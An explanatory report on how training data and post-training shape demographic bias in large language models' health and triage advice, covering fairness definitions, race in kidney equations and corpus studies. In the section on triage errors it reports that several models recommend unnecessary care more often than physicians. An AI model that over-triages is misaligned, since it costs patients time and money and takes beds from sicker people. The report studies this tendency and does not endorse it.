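# Training data and demographic bias in the health advice of large language models

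## How does a language model come to judge who needs urgent care?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and many people now describe their symptoms to a chatbot before calling a doctor, or instead of calling. Suppose two people send a chatbot the same message: "My chest has felt tight for an hour and I feel sick. Should I go to hospital or see how it goes?" One adds "I'm a 50-year-old man", the other "I'm a 50-year-old woman". The chatbot tells the man to call an ambulance and the woman to rest and book an appointment if the feeling lasts.

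That difference could have several causes. The medical text the model learned from may reflect a real gap in how often men and women of fifty have heart attacks, or a habit of doctors, such as taking one kind of patient's chest pain more seriously. The people who later trained the model to give careful answers may have worked mostly from examples about men. Or the patient's sex may have had nothing to do with it, since chatbots usually choose their words partly at random and the same person asking twice could have received both answers. Two replies are not enough to tell these explanations apart. It also isn't obvious that the replies should match, because one standard of fairness (invariance) requires the same answer whoever is asking, while another (calibration) requires answers that follow real differences in risk.

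### How many people ask

OpenAI's July announcement, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), reports that more than 300 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT each week. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) gave the figure as 230 million. Both are the company's own counts and include people who want help with an insurance form or a better sleep routine, so they give little indication of how many ask whether to go to hospital.

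Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* project, which published its first reports in October 2026, collected a year of ChatGPT history from 65,689 adult volunteers in the United States, about 3.4 million conversations in total. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of the conversations, the largest share of any of the 28 subjects, and 49% of the volunteers had at least one conversation that touched on it. A quarter of the health conversations were questions about a symptom or a condition. Health's share of all conversations was highest at around 5 and 6 in the morning, when few doctors' offices are open. People who volunteer their chat history may not resemble other users.

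*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. In it, 34% said they used chatbots for at least one health purpose, 25% to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which would be roughly 40 million people. An earlier poll by KFF, a US health policy organisation, found a similar share of overall use, with 32% having asked a chatbot about health in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026).

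Use of chatbots for health differs by race, income and age. In the Pew survey, 29% of white adults used them for this purpose, compared with 35% of Black adults, 39% of Hispanic adults and 56% of English-speaking Asian adults. Use rose with income, from 28% of lower-income adults to 48% of upper-income adults. People over 65, who have the most illness, were the age group least likely to use them, at 17%.

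Only some of these users also have a doctor's opinion. Among recent users in a survey by West Health, a US nonprofit group, 84% still saw a healthcare provider. But 27% said they asked an AI tool because they did not want to pay for a visit, 16% said they could not get to a provider, and 21% said a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past. A chatbot that had learned to dismiss patients in the same way would turn the people in that last group away again.

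### Pretraining and post-training

Developers build these models in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses a very large collection of web pages, books, journal articles and forum posts. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are fragments about as long as a short word. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. For example, if the text reads "The pain spread from his chest to his left arm" and the model gave "arm" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.1. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. The process repeats over trillions of tokens.

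A language model learns to treat chest pain as urgent because passages about crushing chest pain tend to go on to mention ambulances and heart attacks, not because anyone enters a rule. It learns anything else that tends to follow in the same way. In the example sentence, the model predicts from the word "his" as well as the word "chest", and training does not separate medical facts from details about the person.

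After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Given the message about the tight chest, the model might add more symptoms or a stranger's reply from a forum. Post-training is the further training that shapes how the model answers. Usually, people first write good answers to sample questions, and the model learns to imitate them. Then people, or a second model using written criteria, grade several answers to the same question, and further training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the higher-graded ones.

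OpenAI has described part of this work for health. By June 2026, more than 260 physicians in 60 countries had reviewed over 700,000 sample answers, and their comments become rubrics, lists of what a good answer should do. One quality that physicians grade is "appropriate escalation", meaning whether the answer sends people to care when they need it. The company also mentions "dedicated training" for health, but it presents the rubrics mainly as a way to measure answers and does not explain how far they influence the training. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant, which it released to free users in May 2026, missed warning signs or a needed referral less often than its older models did, and less often than physicians who wrote their own answers to similar conversations. Neither announcement reports whether this overall improvement was equally large for patients of different race, sex or income.

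### Triage, and the cost of an error

When a model answers the message about the tight chest, it is doing triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where. Emergency departments had formal systems for this long before language models. A common one in the United States is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Its manual is the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (fifth edition, 2023).

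An earlier handbook from the Emergency Nurses Association describes up to four decisions that a nurse using the scale makes in order. The nurse first decides whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention immediately; if so, the level is 1. The nurse then decides whether the patient can safely wait, and a patient who should not wait is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many resources the visit will take, such as blood tests, scans or fluids through a drip. Finally, the nurse checks vital signs, such as pulse and breathing rate, which can move a patient to a more urgent level. Teaching material from the Texas Tech University Health Sciences Center (TTUHSC) describes the levels much as the table does; the examples are typical ones.

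| ESI level | Meaning | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a lifesaving intervention immediately | Cardiac arrest |
| 2 | High risk, should not wait | Chest pain that may be a heart attack |
| 3 | Stable, needs several resources | Stomach pain that calls for blood tests and a scan |
| 4 | Stable, needs one resource | A twisted ankle that calls for an X-ray |
| 5 | Not urgent, needs no resources | A repeat prescription |

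Both people with tight chests would probably be level 2. The nurse puts them there by deciding whether they can safely wait. That decision depends more on the nurse's judgment than the others do, so the nurse's impression of the patient can affect it most.

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than the case warrants, and over-triage means rating a patient as more urgent. Under-triage delays treatment. A person having a heart attack waits at home or in the waiting room while heart muscle dies, then reaches treatment sicker and may need a longer hospital stay. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (Lin, 2026) gives an example from a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product launched in January 2026. It advised a check within 24 to 48 hours for patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that can kill.

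Over-triage is often the safer error for an individual patient, but that patient may still lose a day, pay for an emergency visit and have tests that carry risks. It also makes sicker patients wait longer, because the hospital gives a bed and a nurse's attention to someone who could have waited. A system can nearly always reduce either over-triage or under-triage by accepting more of the other. One that sends everyone to hospital under-triages nobody, but it doesn't help decide who needs urgent care. If the balance between the two errors differs between groups of patients, one group faces more delays in care and another faces more bills and unnecessary tests.

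Older language models, at least, seem to lean towards over-triage, meaning they recommend more care than patients need. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to ten physicians and five models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1-32B, MedGemma-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B. For each case, they asked whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed an in-person visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority verdict in 91.7% of its answers, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. Yet most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. The researchers suggest that this may be partly because developers train models to be broadly helpful and harmless, which would place the cause in post-training. They did not test that explanation, and all five models are older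 than GPT-5.5 Instant.

Human triage is also an unreliable standard. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 US emergency departments between 2016 and 2020, and estimated that about a third received the wrong triage level. Triage with the index identified only 66% of critically ill patients. The chance of a wrong level varied with patients' social and demographic characteristics as well as their clinical ones. A model that agrees with a nurse may therefore be wrong, and a model trained on nurses' past decisions is also trained on their mistakes.

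### Chatbots, health products and hospital tools

Quite different products can use the same underlying model. A general chatbot answers questions on any subject and works only from what the user types and anything it retains from earlier chats. The user decides which symptoms to mention and whether to mention age, sex or race.

That makes the advice depend heavily on the user. Lin describes a British trial in which 1,298 adults worked through medical scenarios, some with a chatbot and some with a source of their own choice, usually a search engine. The chatbots ran on three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. When the researchers typed in the full scenarios, the models named the condition 95% of the time and the right course of action 56% of the time. When members of the public typed instead, those figures fell to 34% and 44%, no better than the results for the group without a chatbot.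 People often left out details that the model needed, and small changes in wording or emphasis often led to very different advice.

A consumer health product is a chatbot that a company offers specifically for health, often with a link to the user's own data. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) distinguishes such systems from general chatbots by their sustained focus on health, their use of personal health disclosures and their potential to shape real decisions. Health in ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to US adults in July 2026, can draw on hospital records and data from Apple's Health app if the user permits it. A medical record usually states the patient's age and sex and often race, so the model may have these details even if the user hasn't typed them. The distinction between these products and general chatbots is already becoming less clear.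 In OpenAI's early trial, people with access to a separate health section held more than 70% of their health conversations outside it, and the company responded by making the linked data available in ordinary chats.

A hospital triage tool uses what emergency department staff have recorded, such as the nurse's notes and the vital signs, to suggest a level on a scale like the ESI. The nurse, who can see the patient, makes the decision. Liu and Liu stress that a hospital is responsible for the clinical software it uses, while people often act on a consumer product's answer without a professional reviewing it. Professional review only partly protects against bias, because a nurse who shares the biased assumption behind a suggestion has no reason to overrule it.

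### From the text to the advice, and back

The text used for pretraining records who took part in studies, who received a diagnosis and whose complaints doctors believed. Pretraining carries some of those patterns into the model, and post-training strengthens, weakens or hides them. The model then gives advice as part of a product. Audits compare the advice that different patients receive, most often by changing one detail of the patient's description while keeping the clinical facts fixed. Corrections can then change the text, the training or the finished system.

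An assumption in the training data can be lost at any step in this chain, so it may not appear in the advice. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model chooses between "go now" and "wait", and that after training it gives "go now" a probability of 0.90 for the man with the tight chest and 0.84 for the woman. If the product always gives the likelier answer, it tells both to go to hospital and the gap has no effect. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the gap does affect the advice, but an auditor would need to send each message several hundred times to detect it reliably. For a vaguer complaint, the probability of "go now" might be 0.53 for the man and 0.47 for the woman. The gap is the same size, but a product that always gives the likelier answer would send the man to hospital and tell the woman to wait.

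Post-training can close a gap between demographic groups that the model learned from its training text, for instance if graders reward any answer that sends a person with a tight chest to hospital. It can also open a gap where the text had none. Researchers therefore have to measure both the text and the advice directly, because bias in one is only weak evidence of bias in the other.

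## When should a patient's demographic details change the advice?

Whether the man and the woman with tight chests should get the same answer depends on how much a patient's sex adds to what the symptoms already show. Invariance requires the advice to stay the same when only the patient's group changes. If x stands for the clinical facts in a message, a and b for two groups, and f for the advice, then:

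f(x, a) = f(x, b)

Demographic calibration requires a model to give a demographic detail the weight that evidence about real risk supports. The model's estimate of risk, r, should equal the share of patients with the same facts and the same group who really have the disease:

r(x, a) = P(disease | x, a)

The advice then follows from one threshold for everybody, such as "go to hospital if the risk is above 10%".

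The two standards conflict only when patients with the same clinical facts have different risks of disease in the two groups.

Age should clearly change the advice about chest pain. Heart attacks are far more common at 70 than at 25, and a two-line message about a tight chest contains little else that separates the two patients. A model that ignored age would either send many healthy young people to hospital or leave some older people at home with a heart attack. Sex matters in the same way when pregnancy is possible. Sudden pain low in the abdomen with faintness can mean an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. Advice to a 28-year-old woman, unlike advice to a man of the same age, has to allow for that. For this reason, Young and Matthews (2026) left out obstetric cases when they swapped patients' sex in *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of five models.

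A patient's insurance status shouldn't change how soon a model tells them to get care for a possible stroke. Someone whose face droops and whose speech slurs needs a brain scan immediately, insured or not. People without insurance are more likely to have untreated high blood pressure, a cause of strokes, but that would make their case more urgent, if anything, and the symptoms already put the risk far above any sensible threshold for emergency care. Cost can reasonably change other parts of the answer, such as where to get help with the bill.

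### A worked example

Suppose 2% of people in group A and 6% of people in group B have a disease, and a symptom is five times as common among people with the disease as among people without it. By Bayes' rule, having the symptom multiplies a person's odds of the disease (the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it) by 5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 6% |
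| Odds before the symptom | 0.020 | 0.064 |
| Odds with the symptom | 0.102 | 0.319 |
| Risk with the symptom | 9% | 24% |
| Advice at a 10% threshold | Wait | Go to hospital |

A model that gives two demographic groups different advice for the same symptom fails an invariance test, which requires the advice to stay the same when only the demographic details change. The advice can still be correct for both groups.

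A model that doesn't know a patient's group has to use the average base rate, so its advice depends on the mix of patients. If half the patients belong to B, the model estimates a 17% risk for everyone with the symptom and sends them all to hospital, including people in A, who could have waited. If only 3% belong to B, it estimates a 9.8% risk and tells everyone to wait, including people in B, whose real risk is 24%. When the groups differ in size, ignoring them therefore tends to favor the larger one, because the average risk is closer to that group's risk.

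A patient's demographic group also matters less as other evidence comes in. If a blood test then multiplies the odds by another 100, the risks become 91% and 97%, and both patients need treatment. Demographic details can matter most when a chatbot has only one short message to go on, and they usually matter less when a nurse has test results.

Now suppose that doctors have diagnosed only a third of the cases in B, so the recorded rate is 2%, and that the symptom also multiplies the odds of a recorded diagnosis by 5. For a B patient with the symptom, a model trained on these records gives a risk of 9% and the advice to wait. The real risk is still 24%. Checking the model against the records would not reveal the error, because about 9 in every 100 such patients have a recorded diagnosis. The model would also pass an invariance test, because A and B now get the same answer.

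This is label bias, an error in the recorded outcome that fitting to that outcome cannot remove. Finding it requires measuring illness independently of whether a doctor noticed it, for example by testing a random sample of both groups.

### Equal error rates

Another definition of fairness compares how often each group is harmed by mistakes. Healthy people in both groups should be equally likely to be sent to hospital needlessly, and ill people should be equally likely to be wrongly told to stay at home. This definition became prominent in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be correct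 for both groups.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides could be right, using an equation that holds for any yes-or-no rating:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The base rate, p, is the share of a group that has the condition. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have it. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy people whom the tool flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of ill people whom it misses. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their FPRs must differ, unless the tool never flags a healthy person or never catches an ill one.

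Suppose 2% of group A and 6% of group B have an illness, and that in each group 20% of the people a tool flags are ill and the tool misses 20% of those who are ill. The tool then flags 6.5% of the healthy people in A and 20% of those in B. In Chouldechova's data, the recorded reoffending rates were 39% for white defendants and 51% for Black defendants, so once the predictive values matched, at least one error rate had to differ between the groups.

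Strictly, that result concerns predictive value at a threshold, which can differ between groups even when the underlying scores are well calibrated. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three requirements for the scores themselves. The first is calibration within groups, meaning that about 10% of the people in each group who get a score of 10% have the illness. The other two are that ill people have the same average score in both groups, and that healthy people do too. They proved that all three requirements can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

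The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let healthy people have an average score of x and ill people an average score of y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p. Rearranged, that is:

x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

If both groups have the same x and y, the left side is the same for both, so their base rates must be equal. The exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where every healthy person scores 0 and every ill person scores 1, because the division is then undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that satisfying the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

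People disagree about how much unequal error rates should worry anyone. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain every day in one city and 20% in another. It rains on 8 days out of 10 in the first city and 2 out of 10 in the second. The forecasts are about as good as they could be, because nobody could have picked out the sunny days in advance. Yet the forecast on sunny days was an 80% chance of rain in the first city and only 20% in the second. On this view, unequal error rates are not necessarily a sign of discrimination.

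For triage, that argument seems mostly right. Equalising the errors in the worked example would mean moving the threshold for one group, so people with the same risk would get different advice. But the healthy people in B who go to hospital unnecessarily still pay for the visit, and a hospital should want to know how many there are. The argument also assumes that outcomes are recorded accurately. Chouldechova notes that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the figures then available. Many reoffenders therefore never appear in the data, and a fairness test could mislead if police catch one group more often. Undiagnosed patients in group B create the same problem.

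### Multicalibration

A model can be calibrated within a group and still give bad advice to some of its members. Suppose patients in group A with the symptom have an average risk of 9%, but the quarter of them with diabetes have a real risk of 24% and the rest have a risk of 4%. A model that gives everyone in A a score of 9% is perfectly calibrated for A, yet everyone with diabetes gets the advice to wait. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes a similar point about lending. If Black applicants tend to live in postcodes with high default rates, a score based only on each postcode's average can be calibrated by race and still be unfair to the applicants who would repay.

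Multicalibration, proposed by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, extends the requirement to a large collection of groups that may overlap, such as women over 65, people with diabetes, and women over 65 with diabetes. For every group and every score v, the members with that score must have an average real risk within a small margin, α, of v. In the example, the error would show up if the collection included people in A with diabetes.

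Their algorithm starts with any set of predictions and looks for a group and a score where the predictions are too high or too low on average. It shifts those predictions towards the observed outcomes, then searches again. Each shift reduces the overall squared error, so the process ends, and the final predictions are no less accurate than the original ones. Protecting every conceivable group would require perfect prediction, so the method covers only groups that are reasonably large and can be identified from the available data.

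*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies the method to language models, using groups of prompts in place of groups of people, and reports substantial improvements in the accuracy and calibration of the confidence scores. The guarantee holds only for prompts that resemble those used for the correction. Triage faces a more basic limit. As Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state, the method addresses bias that arises when a model learns from data, not bias already in the data. A multicalibrated model trained on the faulty records would still estimate the risk for a patient in group B at 9%.

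### Race in the kidney equation

Doctors have already debated this question about a much simpler kind of model, the equations that estimate kidney function. They judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring GFR is slow and expensive, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that muscles release into the blood. Earlier studies had found that, at the same measured GFR, Black participants had more creatinine on average than others. The standard US equations therefore raised the estimate for Black patients, by 21.2% in an older version and 15.9% in the 2009 version, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*.

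A patient with a kidney function estimate of 55 would count as having chronic kidney disease, because the usual cut-off is 60, but the 2009 equation raised the estimate to 64 if the patient was Black. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* calls the original explanation for this adjustment, that Black Americans have more muscle, a conjecture, and says the adjustment delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. The racial categories were also rough. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that staff in the study behind the older equation assigned each participant's race without explicit criteria, probably by looking at skin colour.

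Medical students and trainees led the calls for change. According to the National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* (2021), a joint task force with the American Society of Nephrology considered 26 approaches over ten months. In September 2021, the task force recommended a new creatinine equation that omits race and more use of a second blood marker, cystatin C, to confirm the result.

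*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared the options with directly measured GFR in 4,050 people, 14.3% of whom were Black. The errors are medians in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
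| 2009, race adjustment deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the adjustment, as some hospitals had done, produced the largest error for Black patients. Refitting the equation spread the error across all patients. The new equation gives the same result regardless of race, but the difference in error between the groups grew from 3.2 to 7.6. The error for Black patients stayed about the same size but changed direction, so they now look slightly sicker than they are instead of slightly healthier. That probably means earlier diagnosis and referral, but it can also mean a lower dose of a drug that the kidneys clear, or no drug at all.

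Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, defends the old equation, arguing that it led to the same treatment for Black and other patients with the same measured GFR, and projects that the new one will remove a diagnosis of kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults. However, Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, reviewed 12 studies and found that equations with race often overestimated kidney function in Black patients, though the errors varied widely between studies. Equations that used only cystatin C had an average error of 0.5 or less in either group.

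*Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a January 2026 English study of people with moderate kidney disease, reached a similar result. The 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate in Black than in white participants, while the equations that included cystatin C showed no evidence of a difference. So the best answer to the dispute over race was to measure cystatin C, which makes most of the dispute unnecessary where a laboratory can run the test.

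### What race stands in for

Race in a medical formula usually stands in for something nobody has measured. It may be ancestry, since some inherited conditions, such as sickle cell disease, are more common in people whose ancestors lived in particular regions. It may also be exposure to polluted air or dangerous work, or access to screening and treatment. The case for using race is that leaving it out doesn't remove these differences and can make estimates wrong for the patients who have had the worst care.

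Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, give the best evidence for this. They predicted bowel cancer over ten years in 77,836 adults, mostly from community health centres in the southeastern United States. A family history of the disease is a known risk factor. Black participants reported a family history less often than white participants (5.9% against 8.4%) and more often said they didn't know, yet they developed bowel cancer slightly more often. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among white participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants, probably because so much of their family history was missing.

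A model without race treated "no family history" as equally strong evidence of low risk for everyone, so it underestimated the risk for Black participants. Adding race corrected much of this error and raised the share of Black participants in the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%, so more of them would be screened. It barely improved the model's ability to rank patients by risk.

There are also good arguments against adjusting for race. "Black" covers both a recent immigrant from Nigeria and someone whose family has lived in Alabama for two centuries, and their ancestry, exposures and access to care may have little in common. An adjustment can also make the effects of living conditions look biological, which discourages people from looking for the cause. Zink and colleagues warn that adjusting for race may not help when a model learns to predict a biased outcome. In the worked example,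 telling the model that a patient belongs to group B would change nothing, because B has the same base rate as A in the records.

Much of the disagreement is about whether doctors can measure what race stands in for, rather than use race itself. For kidneys, they largely can. For bowel cancer, the obvious replacement is family history, but answers about it are less reliable for some patients. A chatbot can at least ask about symptoms, past illness and medicines before using race. There is a reasonable case for keeping race where it still improves predictions of an outcome that doctors record equally well in every group, at least until something better is available.

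### Models that ignore real differences

Most tests of bias in language models treat any difference between groups as a fault. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. They call the ability to recognise differences that matter "difference awareness", and wrote 16,000 questions to test it. The right answer singles out a group in half of the questions and treats both groups alike in the rest. The answer to one question, for instance, depends on whether US law requires an employer to accommodate a hijab but not a baseball cap.

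Difference awareness is the share of correct answers among the questions where the groups should be treated differently. A second score, contextual awareness, falls when a model also singles out a group where it shouldn't. Guessing gives a score of one third on either. The researchers tested ten models from the Llama-3.1, Mistral, Gemma-2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families between September and December 2024. Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

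Instructions to be unbiased mostly made difference awareness worse. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to find differences where there were none. A hospital that adds "ignore the patient's demographics" to a triage prompt might therefore lose some correct distinctions along with the biased ones, but this is a guess because the questions do not cover medical reasons for treating groups differently.

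The models may be better at recognizing when group differences matter than these scores suggest. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models default to equal treatment because it is the easier judgment. They prompted ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Kimi-K2.6 and Llama-3.1-8B, to judge whether a difference between groups was relevant before answering. Across four sets of questions, this gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 comparisons with other prompts. But correcting a model's first judgment did not always improve its final answer. The questions were also about values, including affirmative action, where people disagree about the correct answer, while whether pregnancy can explain a patient's pain is a more factual question.

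In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025) asked six models to diagnose 117 published cases and say whether the patient's gender was relevant. The prompt told the model it was a female doctor or a male doctor, or didn't mention its gender. Diagnoses were over 90% consistent across these versions. Judgments about whether the patient's gender was relevant were consistent in over 90% of cases for GPT-4.1, 81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 59% for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers didn't check which judgments were correct, but some must have been wrong, because the doctor's gender doesn't affect whether the patient's gender is relevant.

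### How well calibrated are the models in practice?

Most measurements concern a model's confidence in its own answer, not the patient's risk of disease. A model may be 90% confident that a patient belongs at ESI level 3, but that figure does not directly measure the chance of a heart attack. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers.

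Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, ran this test on 16,107 adult visits to a German emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. The errors ranged from 0.099 to 0.355, and the models were systematically overconfident. At the upper end, answers given with 90% confidence might be right about 55% of the time. The study counted an answer as right if it agreed with the nurse's, but Sax and colleagues found that nurses in the US often choose the wrong level too. The published range covers all patients together, so we can't tell from it whether the models were more overconfident about some groups than others.

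Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, did compare patient descriptions, but on medical exam questions instead of triage. They added a sentence about the patient's sexual orientation or religion to 2,364 questions and tested nine models. They measured the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's confidence and whether it was right, which gets worse when either accuracy or calibration does. Describing the patient as homosexual worsened the score by 29% for Llama-3.1-70B and 6% for GPT-5.1. Describing the patient as heterosexual worsened it by 14% for Llama and slightly improved it for GPT-5.1.

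In one case with open-ended answers, GPT-5.1 correctly traced a patient's kidney failure to liver disease. When the patient was described as "homosexual", it attributed the failure to HIV with high confidence, although nothing in the case supported this. HIV is more common among gay men, so the model had learned a real base rate but gave it far more weight than the clinical facts justified.

In one comparison of triage by sex, Young and Matthews checked DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings against hospital admissions and found a calibration gap of only 0.013 between men and women, even though the model under-triaged the female version of paired cases more often. Admission is a doctor's decision, so if doctors admit women less readily than equally ill men, a model's ratings can match the admissions of both sexes and still rate too many women as able to wait.

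## What do the training texts say about who is ill and who is urgent?

Some kinds of medical text cover urgency much more than others. Web pages and journals supply most of the medical text in pretraining. Developers or hospitals usually add clinical notes and triage records later, when they adapt a model to medicine, because these records are confidential and rarely appear on the open web.

| Text | What a model can learn about urgency | What is usually missing |
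|---|---|---|
| Web pages and forums | Which symptoms need immediate care, in everyday words | What the illness turned out to be |
| Journals and textbooks | How common and how dangerous a disease is | What to do at home about an unexplained symptom |
| Exam vignettes | Which findings point to which diagnosis | Vague complaints and people with nothing wrong |
| Clinical notes | How an illness develops and what staff did about it | People who never reached the hospital |
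| Triage records | The level a nurse chose | Whether the level was right |

Clinical guidelines come closest to advice on what someone should do, but they are scarce. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues, 2025) describes HC4, a medical corpus of 89 billion tokens, mostly from journals. Guidelines supply about 0.03 billion of those tokens.

Vignettes, the short invented cases in medical exams, usually give the patient's age and sex in the first sentence or two. Examiners tend to include details because they help with the answer. A model trained on thousands of these cases may learn to treat any stated race or sex as a clue, though people who mention such things to a chatbot are often just describing themselves.

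Four faults in the training text could lead a model to give bad advice to the woman with the tight chest. The text may contain very little about women's heart attacks (a missing group). It may link heart attacks with men more strongly than real cases warrant (a skewed association). It may contain false claims, such as that women exaggerate pain. It may also include the record of a similar patient whose doctor mistook her heart attack for anxiety and sent her home, so that a model trained on that record learns to link her symptoms to anxiety (label bias).

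Researchers can find missing groups and skewed associations by counting words. They have to read the passages to find false claims, and to find label bias they need a measure of illness that doesn't depend on the record.

### Disease and race on the web

In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) counted how often 18 diseases appear near words for race and gender in RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. Its makers built it from web pages, books, Wikipedia, scientific preprints, computer code and question-and-answer forums to imitate the training text of LLaMA-1, Meta's first Llama model.

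Clinicians helped to write the keyword lists. The researchers counted a co-occurrence whenever a race or gender word appeared in a 100-word window around the name of a disease, 50 words on each side. The pattern stayed much the same with windows of 20, 200 and 500 words, but varied somewhat when they used whole documents.

| Group | Share of co-occurring terms | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
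| White | 37.7% | 57.8% |
| Black | 45.7% | 12.1% |
| Hispanic | 7.9% | 18.7% |
| Asian | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Native American | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Pacific Islander | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Male | 56.4% | 49.1% |
| Female | 43.6% | 50.9% |

The shares for race cover only passages that mention race. A racial term appeared near only 8.23% of disease mentions, while a gender term appeared near 43.27%. Gender terms were common in books (64.0%) and Wikipedia (61.7%) but rare in the scientific preprints (4.5%).

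The figure for Black terms is probably too high, because "black" is also a colour. Black stools are a sign of bleeding in the gut, and a keyword search can't distinguish that phrase from a mention of a Black patient. Hansen and colleagues also describe a "white default", in which writers assume that a patient is white and mention race mainly when the patient isn't. Both effects would raise the Black share without any writer claiming that Black people are ill more often.

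Compared with real cases of each disease instead of the whole population, Black terms were too common for every disease except hepatitis B, and Hispanic terms were too rare for nearly every disease. For tuberculosis, a lung infection that is relatively common among Asian Americans, white terms were too common and Asian and Hispanic terms too rare. Female terms appeared too often near HIV and too rarely near rheumatoid arthritis, a joint disease that mostly affects women. GPT-4's invented patients exaggerated some of these patterns and reversed others (see the next section).

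Hansen and colleagues say there is no ideal distribution of demographic groups in the training texts, and that matching the population exactly could nearly erase small groups such as Pacific Islanders. An accurate association can do harm if a model exaggerates it. Most people with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body, are women, but a model that treats lupus as a women's disease will miss it in men.

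### Journals, The Pile and real disease rates

Some of the same researchers applied a similar method to *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2020), a corpus with far more medical text. It combines 22 sources into 825 gibibytes of English text. By weight, 14.4% of it is full medical articles from PubMed Central, a US government archive, 3.1% is abstracts from medical journals, and 18.1% is filtered web pages.

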